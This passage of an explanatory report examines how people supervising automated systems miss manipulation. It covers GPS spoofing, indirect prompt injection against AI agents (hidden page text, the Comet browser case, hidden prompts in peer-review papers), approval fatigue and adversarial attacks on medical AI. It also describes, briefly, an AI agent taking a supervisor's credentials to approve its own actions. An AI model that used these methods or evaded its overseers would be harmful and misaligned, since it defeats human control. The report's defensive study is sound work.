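| Aircraft near conflict zones | Position, often by 50 miles or more | Many crews noticed, but some learned of it from controllers |
| Duke drones | Position, with turns of 30–60° | Operators confirmed 78% of attacks after a warning |
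| Student pilots | Course, distance and speed | Pilots noticed a fault but first blamed their instruments |
| Yacht, second stage | Position, by 2 metres per second | Software run afterwards usually caught it |
| Yacht, first stage | Position, by half a metre per second | Neither the crew nor the software caught it |
| Stuxnet | Plant readings, with a recording | An outside company found the worm |

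The aircraft incidents may overstate how well crews would cope with a deliberate attack on them. NBAA distinguishes crude spoofing from a "coherent" attack, which starts from the aircraft's true position and shifts its course gradually, and is harder both to detect and to carry out. Humphreys explained in Inside GNSS's *GPS Spoofing Experiment Knocks Ship off Course* that an attacker must know the target's true position and speed at every moment to steer it precisely. Ordinary radar can supply that for a ship, but it has trouble tracking a small drone. Coherent attacks are therefore rare in the records partly because they are hard to carry out. They would also be rare if crews never noticed them, and the incident reports aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

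OPSGROUP lists 17 typical signs of spoofing in an aircraft. Only four plainly involve a disagreement with another source of position or a message from outside:

- the GPS position disagrees with the position from the inertial system, which tracks the aircraft's own movements, or from the navigation computer
- the GPS symbol drifts away from the other position symbols on the display
- a handheld GPS receiver disagrees with the aircraft's
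- staff on the ground send a message that the aircraft's data look wrong

Most of the others are failures, sudden changes or absurd values, which a careful attacker would try to avoid. The crew would have to rely mainly on those four to detect slow drift.

Even the four are less independent than they look. On some aircraft, GPS is used to correct the inertial system and the navigation computer, so false positions can corrupt both. A handheld receiver uses signals from the same satellites. OPSGROUP advises crews to place it where it has a view of the sky but the cockpit or airframe blocks signals from the horizon, since the spoofer is usually on the ground. Controllers who use radar can measure the aircraft's position independently, but those who rely on the position the aircraft broadcasts see whatever its GPS reports. Ships have the same problem with AIS, which they use to broadcast their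 positions to each other.

OPSGROUP recommends that pilots set a mechanical watch before departure as an inexpensive, independent check on the aircraft's clock, which spoofing often changes. The watch doesn't help if the attacker keeps the clock correct.

Where people or software caught a believable false position, they did so by comparing it with something the attacker had left alone: the drone's camera, the yacht's compass or a controller's radar. That fits the theoretical argument for independent channels, but the cases are too few and too different to give a meaningful percentage. The student pilots show that having such a channel is not enough, since they had a true map on the screen during the first trip but spent most of their time looking elsewhere.

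The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* is an older and more expensive example, though no attacker was involved. In June 1995, shortly after the ship left Bermuda for Boston, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The unit on the bridge began estimating the ship's position from compass and speed alone, and the crew didn't notice. The error in the estimate grew to 31 kilometres. As Bhatti and Humphreys recount, the crew misidentified one buoy, ignored the absence of another, and kept trusting the display when a lookout reported blue and white water ahead. The ship ran aground minutes later.

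Manufacturers responded by making the loss of a GPS signal more obvious on the bridge, and a second GPS unit became standard. Neither change would expose a spoofer, because a spoofer keeps the signal present and fools both units at once.

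## Language-model systems: hidden instructions in the material they read

In most of the spoofing incidents, the machine and its operator's display relied on the same false data, but a language model and its supervisor can open the same document and receive different text.

A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. Many companies now run one as an agent that can act, for example by clicking through websites, sending e-mail or running commands on a computer. The developer's rules, the user's request and the pages the agent opens all reach the model as one stream of text. An attacker can plant a sentence in a web page, e-mail or document, hoping the model will treat it as an instruction. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. The attacker doesn't need a password because, as Allahbakhsh and colleagues point out, the agent may already have legitimate access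 to files and tools.

### One page, two readers

Suppose a library's web page lists its opening hours, and someone adds an instruction for AI assistants to mention a cake sale. Some agents read the page's code, while others work from a screenshot.

| Where the sentence is | Visitor | Agent reading the code | Agent reading a screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| White letters on a white background | Doesn't see it | Receives it | Usually doesn't receive it |
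| A comment in the code, or a picture's hidden description (metadata) | Doesn't see it | Receives it unless software strips it out | Doesn't receive it |
| Outside the visible area | Doesn't see it | Receives it | Doesn't receive it |
| Small print at the bottom | Can see it but may not read it | Receives it | Receives it after scrolling down |

In the first three rows, the page looks the same to a visitor with or without the sentence, so studying it more carefully won't help, and the only clue is the agent's behaviour. A visitor who asks about opening hours and hears about cake may wonder why, but an instruction to leave something out might not produce any visible sign. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), an account of a public hacking competition, gives the example of an agent that marks an e-mail about a critical deadline as read and omits it from an otherwise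 normal summary.

Hidden instructions have worked against a real product. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes how the security team at Brave, a browser company, hid instructions in a web page using white text and code comments. When a user asked Comet, a rival AI browser, to summarise the page, Comet acted on other sites, for example by fetching one-time passwords from the user's e-mail.

Commands in small print can manipulate an agent even though people can see them. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, planted commands in the privacy policies of copied websites. Six agents from early 2025 followed the commands in 18% to 74% of tests. When 39 people did the same tasks, 38 accepted the doctored policies. People often accept such policies without reading them, so this doesn't show that they would have missed the commands if they had read the text. The participants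 were also not supervising an agent, but a supervisor who skips small print would miss the commands too.

### Hidden instructions in scientific papers

Journals and conferences ask researchers to review papers before accepting them, and some reviewers use a language model to help. In July 2025, the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that authors had used white text and microscopic type to hide instructions to such models in papers on arXiv, a website where researchers share work before formal publication. Some job applicants were already known to have hidden instructions to screening software in their CVs.

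Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched arXiv for typical phrases and found 18 such papers, one more than the newspaper had found. Ten contained instructions to give a favourable review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The instructions in the other three outlined the whole review, including which minor faults to mention.

The search worked because a search engine, like a language model, processes the text in a file whatever its colour, while someone reading the paper normally would have seen blank space. The true number of such papers is unknown because the search could find only wording that Lin thought to look for. Authors could also have hidden an instruction in the version they submitted for review, which is usually confidential, and deleted it before posting the paper publicly.

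Lin recommends that journals automate the inspection by comparing the text stored in a file with the text that image-recognition software reads from a picture of the page. The comparison works even though the attacker controls both versions and neither is an independent channel, because giving the model text that people can't see requires making the two versions differ.

Finding the hidden text did not show why it was there. One author planned to withdraw their paper, while another defended the instruction as a trap for lazy reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin rejects that defence, arguing that a real trap would contain a neutral instruction, as when teachers hide a request for an out-of-place word like "banana" in an essay assignment. All the instructions in the 18 papers instead favoured the authors.

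The rules for reviewers varied too. In July 2025, the publisher Elsevier banned AI from peer review, while Springer Nature and Wiley allowed limited use if reviewers disclosed it. Starting with its 2026 meeting, the AI conference AAAI gives every paper an AI-generated review without a score, in addition to the usual human reviews. Lin presents this as a model for controlled use, not as a response to the hidden instructions.

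Hidden instructions can have a large effect. In an experiment that Lin cites, they raised AI review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. In Lin's own test, however, they had no effect when the user explicitly asked for critical comments. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that some models are still highly vulnerable and others much more resistant.

Authors can also influence an AI reviewer without hiding any text. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) describes software that rewords a paper's abstract while leaving the science unchanged. The strongest version succeeded in about 38% of attempts and raised one model's ratings by an average of 1.31 points out of 10. It took about five minutes and cost about a dollar per paper. Comparing the stored text with the printed page would not reveal the rewording, which is hard to tell from ordinary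 editing.

### Whether people notice a compromised agent

Most research on prompt injection measures how often models follow the injected instructions or how well automatic detectors work. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) divides existing benchmarks into those two groups, and neither group measures what a human supervisor notices.

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 participants work with agents that the researchers had compromised. Each person did three of nine tasks, such as choosing the best job candidate from several CVs when a hidden instruction favoured one of them. Five of the nine tasks used prompt injection, and the others tampered with the agent's memory or tools. After the last task, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

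Li and colleagues report that among people who had seen only a general warning at the start, 8.6% noticed something and 2.7% correctly described the attack. They present 8.6% as a share of participants, but it is more likely a share of tasks, because they give two sizes for that group, 101 and 183, and no whole number of people out of either yields 8.6%. Across all groups, they count 85 of the 303 people (28%) as having perceived an attack, presumably in at least one task.

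A second group saw a small reminder beside every answer, and 20% of them noticed something. A third group saw a pop-up that interrupted their work when the agent produced suspicious output, and 25% of them noticed something. The effect of the pop-up varied by task.

| Task | Noticed something, warning at the start only | Noticed something, pop-up |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 9.8% | 50% |
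| Writing a cover letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Answering e-mail | 9.3% | 15% |
| Choosing transport for a trip | 7.9% | 15% |
| All nine tasks | 8.6% | 25% |

Li and colleagues suggest that the pop-up helped most where people could easily check the agent's work. A bad cover letter is obvious to anyone who reads it, but checking whether a fare is inflated means looking up prices. The pop-up figure for each task appears to come from only about 20 people, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

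Even 25% is low, given that the pop-up appeared at the right moment. The drone operators in the Duke experiment also received warnings and confirmed 78% of attacks, but they had a camera view to check and knew exactly what to look for. A real supervisor may not get a pop-up, because it appears only if software has already flagged the output as suspicious.

Every task contained an attack, so the study could not measure a false-alarm rate. The researchers asked participants only at the end whether they had noticed anything, so the answers also don't show whether anyone became suspicious in time to stop the agent.

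In the study, people noticed something in 24% of cases where they said the agent's output didn't match their expectations, compared with 7% of other cases. But the mismatch may not have made them suspicious, since someone who has already spotted a problem will naturally say that the output was unexpected. Li and colleagues also report that technical experts noticed something less often than other users (6.8% of the time compared with 9.6%), but that gap is small enough to be due to chance.

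In a smaller study, people stopped an agent more often than they recognised what was wrong. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested 22 people on 16 web pages with manipulative designs, such as a pre-ticked box or an extra item added to the shopping basket. These designs target ordinary visitors and are not injected instructions. Each person did eight tasks alone and supervised eight more tasks by watching recordings of OpenAI's browsing agent, Operator, which they could pause or reject.

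The paper states that, on 14 of the 16 pages, supervision reduced the number of people manipulated, but its table shows an improvement on ten, no difference on four and a worse result on two. People said they had noticed no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they supervised and 59% of those they did alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Supervisors often stopped the agent because it did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. Some looked only at the product the agent had chosen and missed manipulative claims elsewhere on the page.

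Developers who supervise coding agents describe similar cues. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 of them. Asked why they step in, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% said it was about to run a risky command. Supervisors therefore mostly watch for work that strays from the task, and an injected instruction would not trigger that check if the visible work still matched the task.

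### What an approval request shows

Many agents ask for permission before they take certain actions, which gives the supervisor a chance to stop an attack even without seeing the planted text. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found such requests in 15 of the 21 agent systems it examined.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) measured how well people use such policies. In the experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks they had set. The other seven went beyond those tasks, for example by reading the user's bank transactions or publicly announcing that the user was travelling. No attacker was involved, but an injected instruction could cause the same actions.

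People who had to approve every action blocked the seven unrequested actions 59.6% of the time and allowed the necessary ones 94.1% of the time. If a block counts as a flag, their sensitivity (*d′*) was about 1.8, the same as the Duke drone operators'. The true figure may be slightly higher, because one of the seven unrequested actions was a harmless call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of people approved. Without that call, *d′* is about 2.0.

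These conditions were favourable because the researcher had described each action accurately in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money. But coding agents often show the command they want to run instead of its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports about agents and users' files, found that uninformative requests contributed to 31 of them. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

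A plain-language explanation is easier to read, but the agent may have written it. If an injected instruction controls the agent, the attacker may also influence the explanation. In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) warns that fluent explanations can take the place of evidence and treats the supervisor's understanding as a target for attackers.

One remedy is to have separate software write the approval request, based on what the action will do. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested this with language models as the approvers. The agent's justifications made them more likely to approve actions that broke the rules, and a description based on the action's real effect largely removed that influence. This has not been tested with human approvers. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) recommends also showing where the data behind a request came from. That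 could expose an injection directly, because the approver could see that a payment request came from a stranger's e-mail rather than from the user.

Showing supervisors more of an agent's work is not enough to ensure that they catch its errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who read a detailed list of an agent's steps missed small errors with serious effects, even though these were ordinary mistakes that nobody had tried to hide. According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), the researchers then designed a display to make errors easier to find, but it raised people's confidence more than their accuracy.

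### How frequent requests affect scrutiny

Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each action and made only 18 decisions. Wang, Li and Tian say a coding agent can ask for permission dozens of times during one task, and argue that users come to approve requests automatically. Some users turn the requests off, and doing so contributed to 80 of the 290 reports about users' files.

People's effort also produces few useful refusals. If 1 request in 1,000 came from an attack and people refused requests at the same rates as in Yan's experiment, only about 1 refusal in 100 would stop an attack, and the rest would hold up necessary work.

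The best long-term evidence comes from code review, where a person decides whether to accept an agent's finished changes. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews. As reviewers gained experience with agents' code, their approval rate for it rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The agents' changes did not get smaller, and approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period.

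This pattern is consistent with fatigue, but reviewers may also have learned, correctly, that the agents' code was usually good. The study doesn't show how many harmful changes passed review.

Reducing the number of approval requests may not help by itself. Another group in Yan's experiment first set a rule (always allow, always ask or never allow) for each of four kinds of action. They received about 11 requests instead of 18, but blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked about an unrequested action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything. The reason is unclear. People who strongly objected to a kind of action may have chosen "never" and so received no request, which would raise the approval rate among the rest. But that can't explain why the group blocked so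 few unrequested actions overall, because the 40% they blocked includes those stopped by a "never" rule.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise developers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference. An agent that learns from a tired user's approvals could stop asking permission for the actions an attacker wants.

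Careful review of the finished code doesn't make up for hasty approvals, because an agent that reads a password file and sends the contents elsewhere can still deliver flawless code. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to do this than those who did not (70% against 43%). These figures are self-reported, and approving a routine action quickly may be reasonable. A log of the agent's actions could reveal a theft, but only 20% of the developers said they kept or checked one.

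## Experiments on attention, trust and detection tools

Workplace records, such as those of code reviewers, seldom distinguish fatigue from well-founded trust. Laboratory experiments can vary these influences one at a time. Most involve no attacker, so they show why people miss things in general rather than how often they miss manipulated inputs.

### Rare targets and long watches

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools in pictures of overlapping, semi-transparent objects, a rough imitation of X-rayed luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

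In later experiments, Wolfe's team found that rarity mostly shifted the criterion and hardly changed sensitivity (*d′*). People who were shown few targets missed more of them but also raised fewer false alarms, which is the direction the best threshold moves when targets are rare. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff proposed in 2007 that people get used to pressing "no" and press it too fast. When participants could correct their last answer, the effect largely disappeared. But it remained when Wolfe's team gave people the same chance in the luggage task, so hasty key presses can't explain all of it.

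The low-prevalence effect also occurs in professionals at work. In a study published in 2013, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe inserted mammograms with known diagnoses into a hospital's normal screening, where cancer is very rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers, compared with 12% when they read the same cases in a set that was half cancers. If the effect carries over to attacks, studies in which half the images are altered overstate the share of altered images that the same people would catch at work, and probably their false-alarm rate too.

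Attention also declines over a long watch. In 1948, Norman Mackworth published experiments prompted by wartime radar operators who were missing submarines. People watched a pointer that moved one step every second and had to report the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and 26% in the second, after which performance roughly levelled off. A supervisor's shift lasts much longer than half an hour, so an attacker can wait until attention has dropped.

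### When the AI misses a cancer

When an AI system finds nothing, its supervisor has another reason to stop looking. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a pilot study of this, led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham. Ten mammogram readers interpreted a set of cases without AI, and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas and scores them from 0 to 100. The final analysis covered 60 cases, including 14 in which the patient had cancer and the AI missed it. On those 14, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

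Chen's study weakens Zhou and Zuley's untested expectation that radiologists would easily see when faint noise had fooled an AI. Such noise leaves the visible tissue unchanged, but the tissue was unchanged there too, and readers still overlooked cancers that they had mostly found without AI. The comparison isn't exact, because a good AI misses these cancers even without an attack. An attacker could hide an obvious tumour from the AI, and a reader would be less likely to overlook it.

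Wrong marks did not mislead readers in the same way. In another 14 cases, the AI marked something on the mammogram of a healthy woman. Readers correctly cleared 21% of these cases when working alone and 39% with the AI. In one case, six of the ten readers wrongly marked a suspicious area when working alone, but two did so with the AI, even though it had put three marks on the images. The AI's scores for those marks were 35, 35 and 10, which may have reassured readers.

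When the AI missed a cancer, readers made 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47, and each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These changes are small compared with the drop in the hit rate, which fell by almost half. Some readers may therefore have looked at the cancer and dismissed it, which is one form of automation bias.

Everyone read the cases alone first, so the study can't fully separate the AI's influence from the effect of a second reading. The AI was also wrong in 28 of the 60 cases. A tool that is nearly always right would probably earn more trust, and its rare errors might be harder to catch.

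In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues came closer to staging an attack by choosing which suggestions would be wrong. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category of suspicion that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 45%. Experience helped more here than in the studies of fake X-rays, perhaps because the task was ordinary diagnosis, which radiologists practise every day.

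### Whether repeated attacks limit themselves

In *Position*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) argue that frequent attacks also reduce trust in the AI, which limits their effect. If a person notices the errors an attack causes, they rely on the AI less, and once they stop relying on it, further attacks on it can't affect their decisions. Spoofing near conflict zones has similarly led airline crews to distrust their terrain warnings.

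Fan and colleagues turned the argument into a model. After each task, the person's reliance on the AI becomes a weighted average of their previous reliance and their latest experience:

$$r^*_{i+1}=\alpha\, r^*_i+(1-\alpha)\,r_{i+1}$$

The person accepts the AI's answer while their reliance on the AI stays above a threshold, and otherwise decides alone. A run of good answers can restore reliance, which an attacker who waits could exploit.

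Suppose there are ten tasks, an attack always causes an error if the person is relying on the AI, and the person errs on 10% of tasks when working alone. Suppose also that the person works alone after an attack. If only two attacks are planned, far apart, they trust the AI again after three tasks. In the other cases, they work alone for all the remaining tasks, as Fan and colleagues assume. Fan and colleagues' formulas then give these expected numbers of wrong decisions.

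| Tasks attacked | AI normally errs on 20% of tasks | AI normally errs on 1% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| First | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Last | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| First and second | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Ninth and tenth | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| First and last | 3.3 | 2.4 |

Two attacks do the most damage when they are far apart, because right after the first attack the person is already working without the AI. In a simulation by Fan and colleagues, with an AI that errs on 20% of tasks, the most effective plan used only two of a possible ten attacks.

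The table also shows that, in the model, a single attack on the first task leaves a team with the weaker AI slightly better off than no attack, because the person stops using an AI that is worse than they are. The same attack does lasting harm when the AI is the stronger one, since the person loses good advice. Someone who stopped trusting KataGo after it lost one ring of stones and chose every later move alone would play far worse. An attacker who wants to sabotage a system may therefore want the person to notice its errors.

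The argument is weakest for a rare attack on a system with a good record. A thief who wants one parcel needs to succeed only once, so it doesn't matter to the thief if the operator distrusts the drone afterwards. Trust also falls only if the person discovers the error, and radiologists who accepted inserted tumours as real had no reason to trust the scanner less. Fan and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that an attack never fools the person's own judgement.

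The mathematical analysis and the simulation had no human participants, and they make different assumptions about people. The analysis gives most weight to recent experience, while the simulation gives 80% of the weight to past reliance. Human data on this are generally scarce. Fan and colleagues searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples from 2021 to 2025 and found nine that dealt meaningfully with human factors.

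### Ten households and a heating system

*Doing cybersecurity at home* (Vasalou, Benton and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few field experiments on attacks against an AI. In early 2023, the researchers installed a smart radiator valve in ten English households, with 18 participants in total. An app called Squid learned how warm each household wanted a room at different energy prices, then adjusted the radiator as the price changed every half-hour. The researchers staged six attacks on each household over four weeks, all designed to make the room colder.

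Squid's model was simple enough to write on one line. Before it learned anything about a household, it set the target temperature in degrees Celsius from the price *p* in pence per kilowatt-hour:

$$\text{target}=22-0.245\,p$$

At the study's average price of 12.5 pence, the target is about 19 °C. An attacker can lower the target by feeding the model false preferences, which changes the two numbers in the formula, or by falsifying the price, *p*. If the price appears to triple, the target falls to about 13 °C even though the model is working correctly.

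| Attack | What the researchers did | Noticed |
|---|---|---|
| False preferences | Entered 40 settings of 7.5 or 10 °C within 20 minutes | 20 of 20 |
| False preferences, hidden | Entered the same settings over an hour and hid them from the app's log | 19 of 20 |
| False prices | Tripled the displayed price for five hours | 8 of 20 |

These counts come from Vasalou and colleagues' description of each attack. They add up to 47, but the paper reports 48 correct diagnoses, or 80% of the 60 attacks. Five households also raised eight false alarms in total. The researchers did not count the occasions on which a household could have raised a false alarm, so the study gives no false-alarm rate or *d′*.

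Conditions strongly favoured detection. Participants had a half-hour training session with a live demonstration of the first attack, knew that more would come, and earned £10 for each one they diagnosed. The researchers usually timed attacks for when people were at home. Fifteen participants regularly checked the app for attacks, often every day, but even under these conditions five people stopped looking as the weeks passed and reacted only to cues such as a cold room. One said that she had forgotten about the attacks by then. The cold was an independent sign of an attack, but it was also the harm that detection was supposed to prevent.

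False prices were hard to notice partly because participants didn't pay them. The prices came from 2019 records, and twelve people ignored price when looking for attacks. People who pay the displayed price might be better at noticing when it's false.

But some people noticed the high price and the low temperature and concluded that the AI was behaving sensibly. One participant, Maya, recalled thinking "it's the logic of the AI". Vasalou and colleagues quote this as an example of someone explaining an attack away. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (McAreavey, Liu and colleagues, 2024), from the same project, uses the same quotation to illustrate a successful detection, but the words fit the first reading better. Another participant, Simone, had the same thought but went on to suspect that someone had changed the price.

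Responding to attacks also made later ones harder to recognise. Removing false preferences meant resetting the model, which erased what it had learned. Eight households did not consistently retrain it afterwards, so they were left with unfamiliar default settings and often couldn't tell whether a low temperature was normal. One participant gave up retraining because another attack would only undo the work, which left the household with a worse heating system.

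### Explanations and heat maps

Developers often hope that people will catch more errors if they can see how an AI reached its answer. Squid offered several such explanations, including charts of the model, a log of its decisions, and a gauge whose needle moved into a red zone when the household's apparent price sensitivity was unusual.

The gauge helped with hidden attacks because it still showed the effect of the false settings on the model after the log was cleared. Some participants noticed the needle when the log looked normal. But three participants' own heating habits had pushed the needle into the red. Another participant treated a red reading as proof of an attack even though the temperature and everything else she checked looked fine.

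The detailed charts were the least used feature before and during the attacks. A simpler chart prevented one false alarm by showing Maya that the model should choose 15 °C at a price of about 30 pence. Most people relied on the log, and some looked only for settings they had not entered, a check that can't reveal a false price. McAreavey and colleagues had no group without explanations, so nobody knows how many attacks people would have noticed without them.

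An explanation of this kind can also make a manipulation more convincing. Squid's charts correctly showed that a high price leads to a low temperature, so a person who checks the reasoning will find no error in it even if the price is false.

For images, the usual explanation is a heat map, which colours the parts of a picture that most influenced the model. If a model misclassifies a car park as a landing pad because of a patterned tarpaulin, the map should highlight the tarpaulin. McCoppin and colleagues point out that attackers can manipulate the map too. They show one adversarial image whose map reveals the attacker's target class and another whose map hides it. A supervisor who trusted the second map would be worse off than with no map.

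McCoppin and colleagues suggest comparing the heat map with a prediction of where a person would look, since a mismatch could point to tampering. They acknowledge that attackers can fool models of human attention too. They also built a prototype in which people use heat maps to sort images into "poisoned" and "benign", but they report no results from it.

### Alarms and training

Detection software can help supervisors by increasing the proportion of attacks among the inputs they check. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is manipulated, and the software flags 90% of manipulated inputs and 1% of the others. About 1 in 12 flagged inputs is then manipulated. If a supervisor who recognizes 75% of attacks and mistakes 15% of normal inputs for attacks checked only the flagged inputs, 31% of the inputs they identified as attacks would be manipulated, compared with 0.5% if they checked every input. Together,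 the supervisor and software would catch about 68% of attacks. This calculation assumes that the supervisor's mistakes are unrelated to the software's, which is doubtful if the same attacks are hard for both to detect.

Supervisors can't catch attacks that the alarm misses, and attackers can train their attacks to evade alarms, as the illusory attacks on simulated agents showed. An alarm also has to come with something people can check, such as the camera the Duke drone operators had. Pop-ups about compromised agents seemed to help less when the agent's work was hard to check.

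Training had mixed results. Examples and tips did little to help most readers of altered mammograms or people judging retouched face morphs. In the heating study, people who had trained on one attack recognised its hidden version almost every time, but most missed the false prices. One of them guessed that expectation had shaped what they detected.

Training also affected what people did after noticing an attack. A separate app asked participants four or five questions, named the type of attack and recommended a remedy. People reached the right diagnosis 90% of the time for the attack they had trained on, but the wrong one 60% of the time for the other two, usually because their answers led the app to the familiar attack. This mistake was harmless for hidden false preferences, which had the same remedy as the familiar attack, but for false prices it led people to reset a model that had nothing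 wrong with it. The app was more useful for ruling attacks out, and people used it to dismiss all eight false alarms.

In *User experiences with simulated cyber-physical attacks on smart home IoT* (2023), householders had similar trouble with attacks on ordinary smart devices. Over time they noticed more of the attacks and worked out rules for recognising them, but they still could not identify them well or tell them apart. The researchers recommended training and automatic intrusion detection.

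Practice may work better when it continues on the job. Wolfe's team found that short bursts of searching with frequent targets and full feedback kept people alert during later periods when targets were rare. The bursts made people more willing to report a target, which increased both hits and false alarms. Airports use a related method, projecting images of fictional weapons into scans of real luggage.

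### The supervisor as a target

All these aids give the attacker something new to attack. Vasalou's team made their diagnostic app separate from Squid because an attacker who controlled Squid could otherwise have altered the advice too. To examine this problem, Ditz and colleagues treated human oversight as a computer application and worked through STRIDE, a standard checklist of six kinds of threat.

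They looked for threats to ordinary security and to four things a supervisor needs: an understanding of the AI system, the power to intervene, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job properly.

| Threat | Example | What it damages |
|---|---|---|
| False identity | Someone steals a supervisor's password and acts in their name | Control over their own actions |
| Tampering | An attacker alters the AI's training data | Understanding of the AI |
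| Untraceable actions | A bribed supervisor does something forbidden and edits the log | Proper intentions |
| Disclosure | An attacker reads data sent between the AI and the supervisor | Confidentiality |
| Denial of service | An attacker floods the supervisors' network with traffic | Power to intervene |
| Gaining privileges | The AI acquires enough rights to overrule the supervisor | Power to intervene |

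A supervisor can therefore recognise an attack and still fail to stop it. A drone operator in a distant control room can't order the drone home if the attacker cuts the connection. Ditz and colleagues also consider an AI agent that attacks its own oversight, for example by finding a supervisor's credentials and using them to approve its own actions.

They propose six safeguards as a minimum: software that detects intruders, encryption, management of network traffic, openness about a system's components and training data, staff training, and red teaming, in which a friendly team plays the attacker. They did not test whether any of these improves oversight, and they leave each organisation to estimate how likely and how harmful each threat is.

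Most of the six measures protect computers and connections. Encryption stops someone from changing a camera image on its way to the control room, but a painted landing mark is already in the picture when the camera takes it. An opponent's legal moves in Go would pass every technical check. The proposed training covers phishing, threats and bribery, but not practice at recognising manipulated inputs. Red teaming could fill that gap if the team staged attacks during ordinary shifts and recorded how many the supervisors flagged and how many false alarms they raised.

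## Field tests and risk assessments: whether the game results carry over to sensors

A red team attacking a drone would face very different conditions from the researchers who beat KataGo. Everyone at a Go board sees the whole position without error. A drone's camera covers only part of the ground, its instruments make errors, and an attacker can use paint, mirrors, lasers or radio signals. Most, but not all, of these differences make a manipulation harder to notice than in Go.

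### Six differences from Go

No published experiment appears to have tested the same people on both Go and sensor data, so the comparison below relies on argument, supported in places by measurements from one of the two domains.

| Feature | Go | Sensors | Effect of the difference on detection | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View | Whole board | Part of the scene | Harder with sensors | Argued |
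| Data | Exact | Noisy | Harder, unless noise also spoils the attack | Calculated |
| Rules | Fixed | Open | Harder | Argued |
| Outcome | Clear once players agree on scoring | Often uncertain | Harder | Argued |
| Time | Often dozens of moves | Sometimes seconds | Harder | Response times measured, but not the benefit of extra time |
| Supervisor's information | Same as the program's | May differ from the AI's | Easier or harder | Partly measured |

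Every stone on a Go board is visible, but a drone's video feed may not show an object that is behind a tree or just outside the picture. An attacker can therefore remove an object from the feed without leaving an obvious gap.

A supervisor has less to watch for in Go, where an opponent can only place a stone or pass, than in driving, where someone attacking the car can switch to a laser when a sticker stops working.

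Supervisors need to know the outcome because people learn from feedback. A finished Go game has a winner, although the argument over the pass attack showed that the winner depends on the scoring rules. If a drone makes an unexplained detour, nobody may ever find out whether the cause was wind, a faulty compass or an attacker, so a supervisor who raised the alarm can't learn whether it was justified.

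In the last row of the table, supervisors can be better off with sensors than with Go. A Go supervisor has nothing to check the board against, and other strong programs shared KataGo's weakness. A person in a self-driving car can check the sensors by looking out of the window. A remote supervisor who receives only processed data cannot make that check and may have less information about the scene than the AI.

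### How noise lowers the hit rate

Suppose a supervisor watches for false shifts in a drone's reported position and accepts false alarms on 5% of untouched readings. If the errors follow a bell curve, the threshold lies 1.645 standard deviations above the normal average, and the hit rate is

$$H=\Phi(d'-1.645)$$

where Φ converts a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. A false shift twice as large as the sensor's standard deviation gives a sensitivity (*d′*) of 2 and a hit rate of about 64%. If the noise doubles and the shift stays the same, *d′* falls to 1 and the hit rate to about 26%.

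| Noise | *d′* | Hit rate at 5% false alarms | False-alarm rate needed to keep 64% hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 4 | 99% | 0.01% |
| Original | 2 | 64% | 5% |
| Double | 1 | 26% | 26% |
| Four times | 0.5 | 13% | 44% |

This calculation assumes that all the uncertainty comes from the sensor, but people also judge the same picture differently from one moment to the next. If this inconsistency initially contributed as much uncertainty as the sensor, doubling the sensor noise would lower the hit rate to about 35% instead of 26%. In Go there is no sensor noise, so an onlooker's mistakes come from their understanding of the game. They can improve that understanding by studying, but studying can't reduce the noise in a camera.

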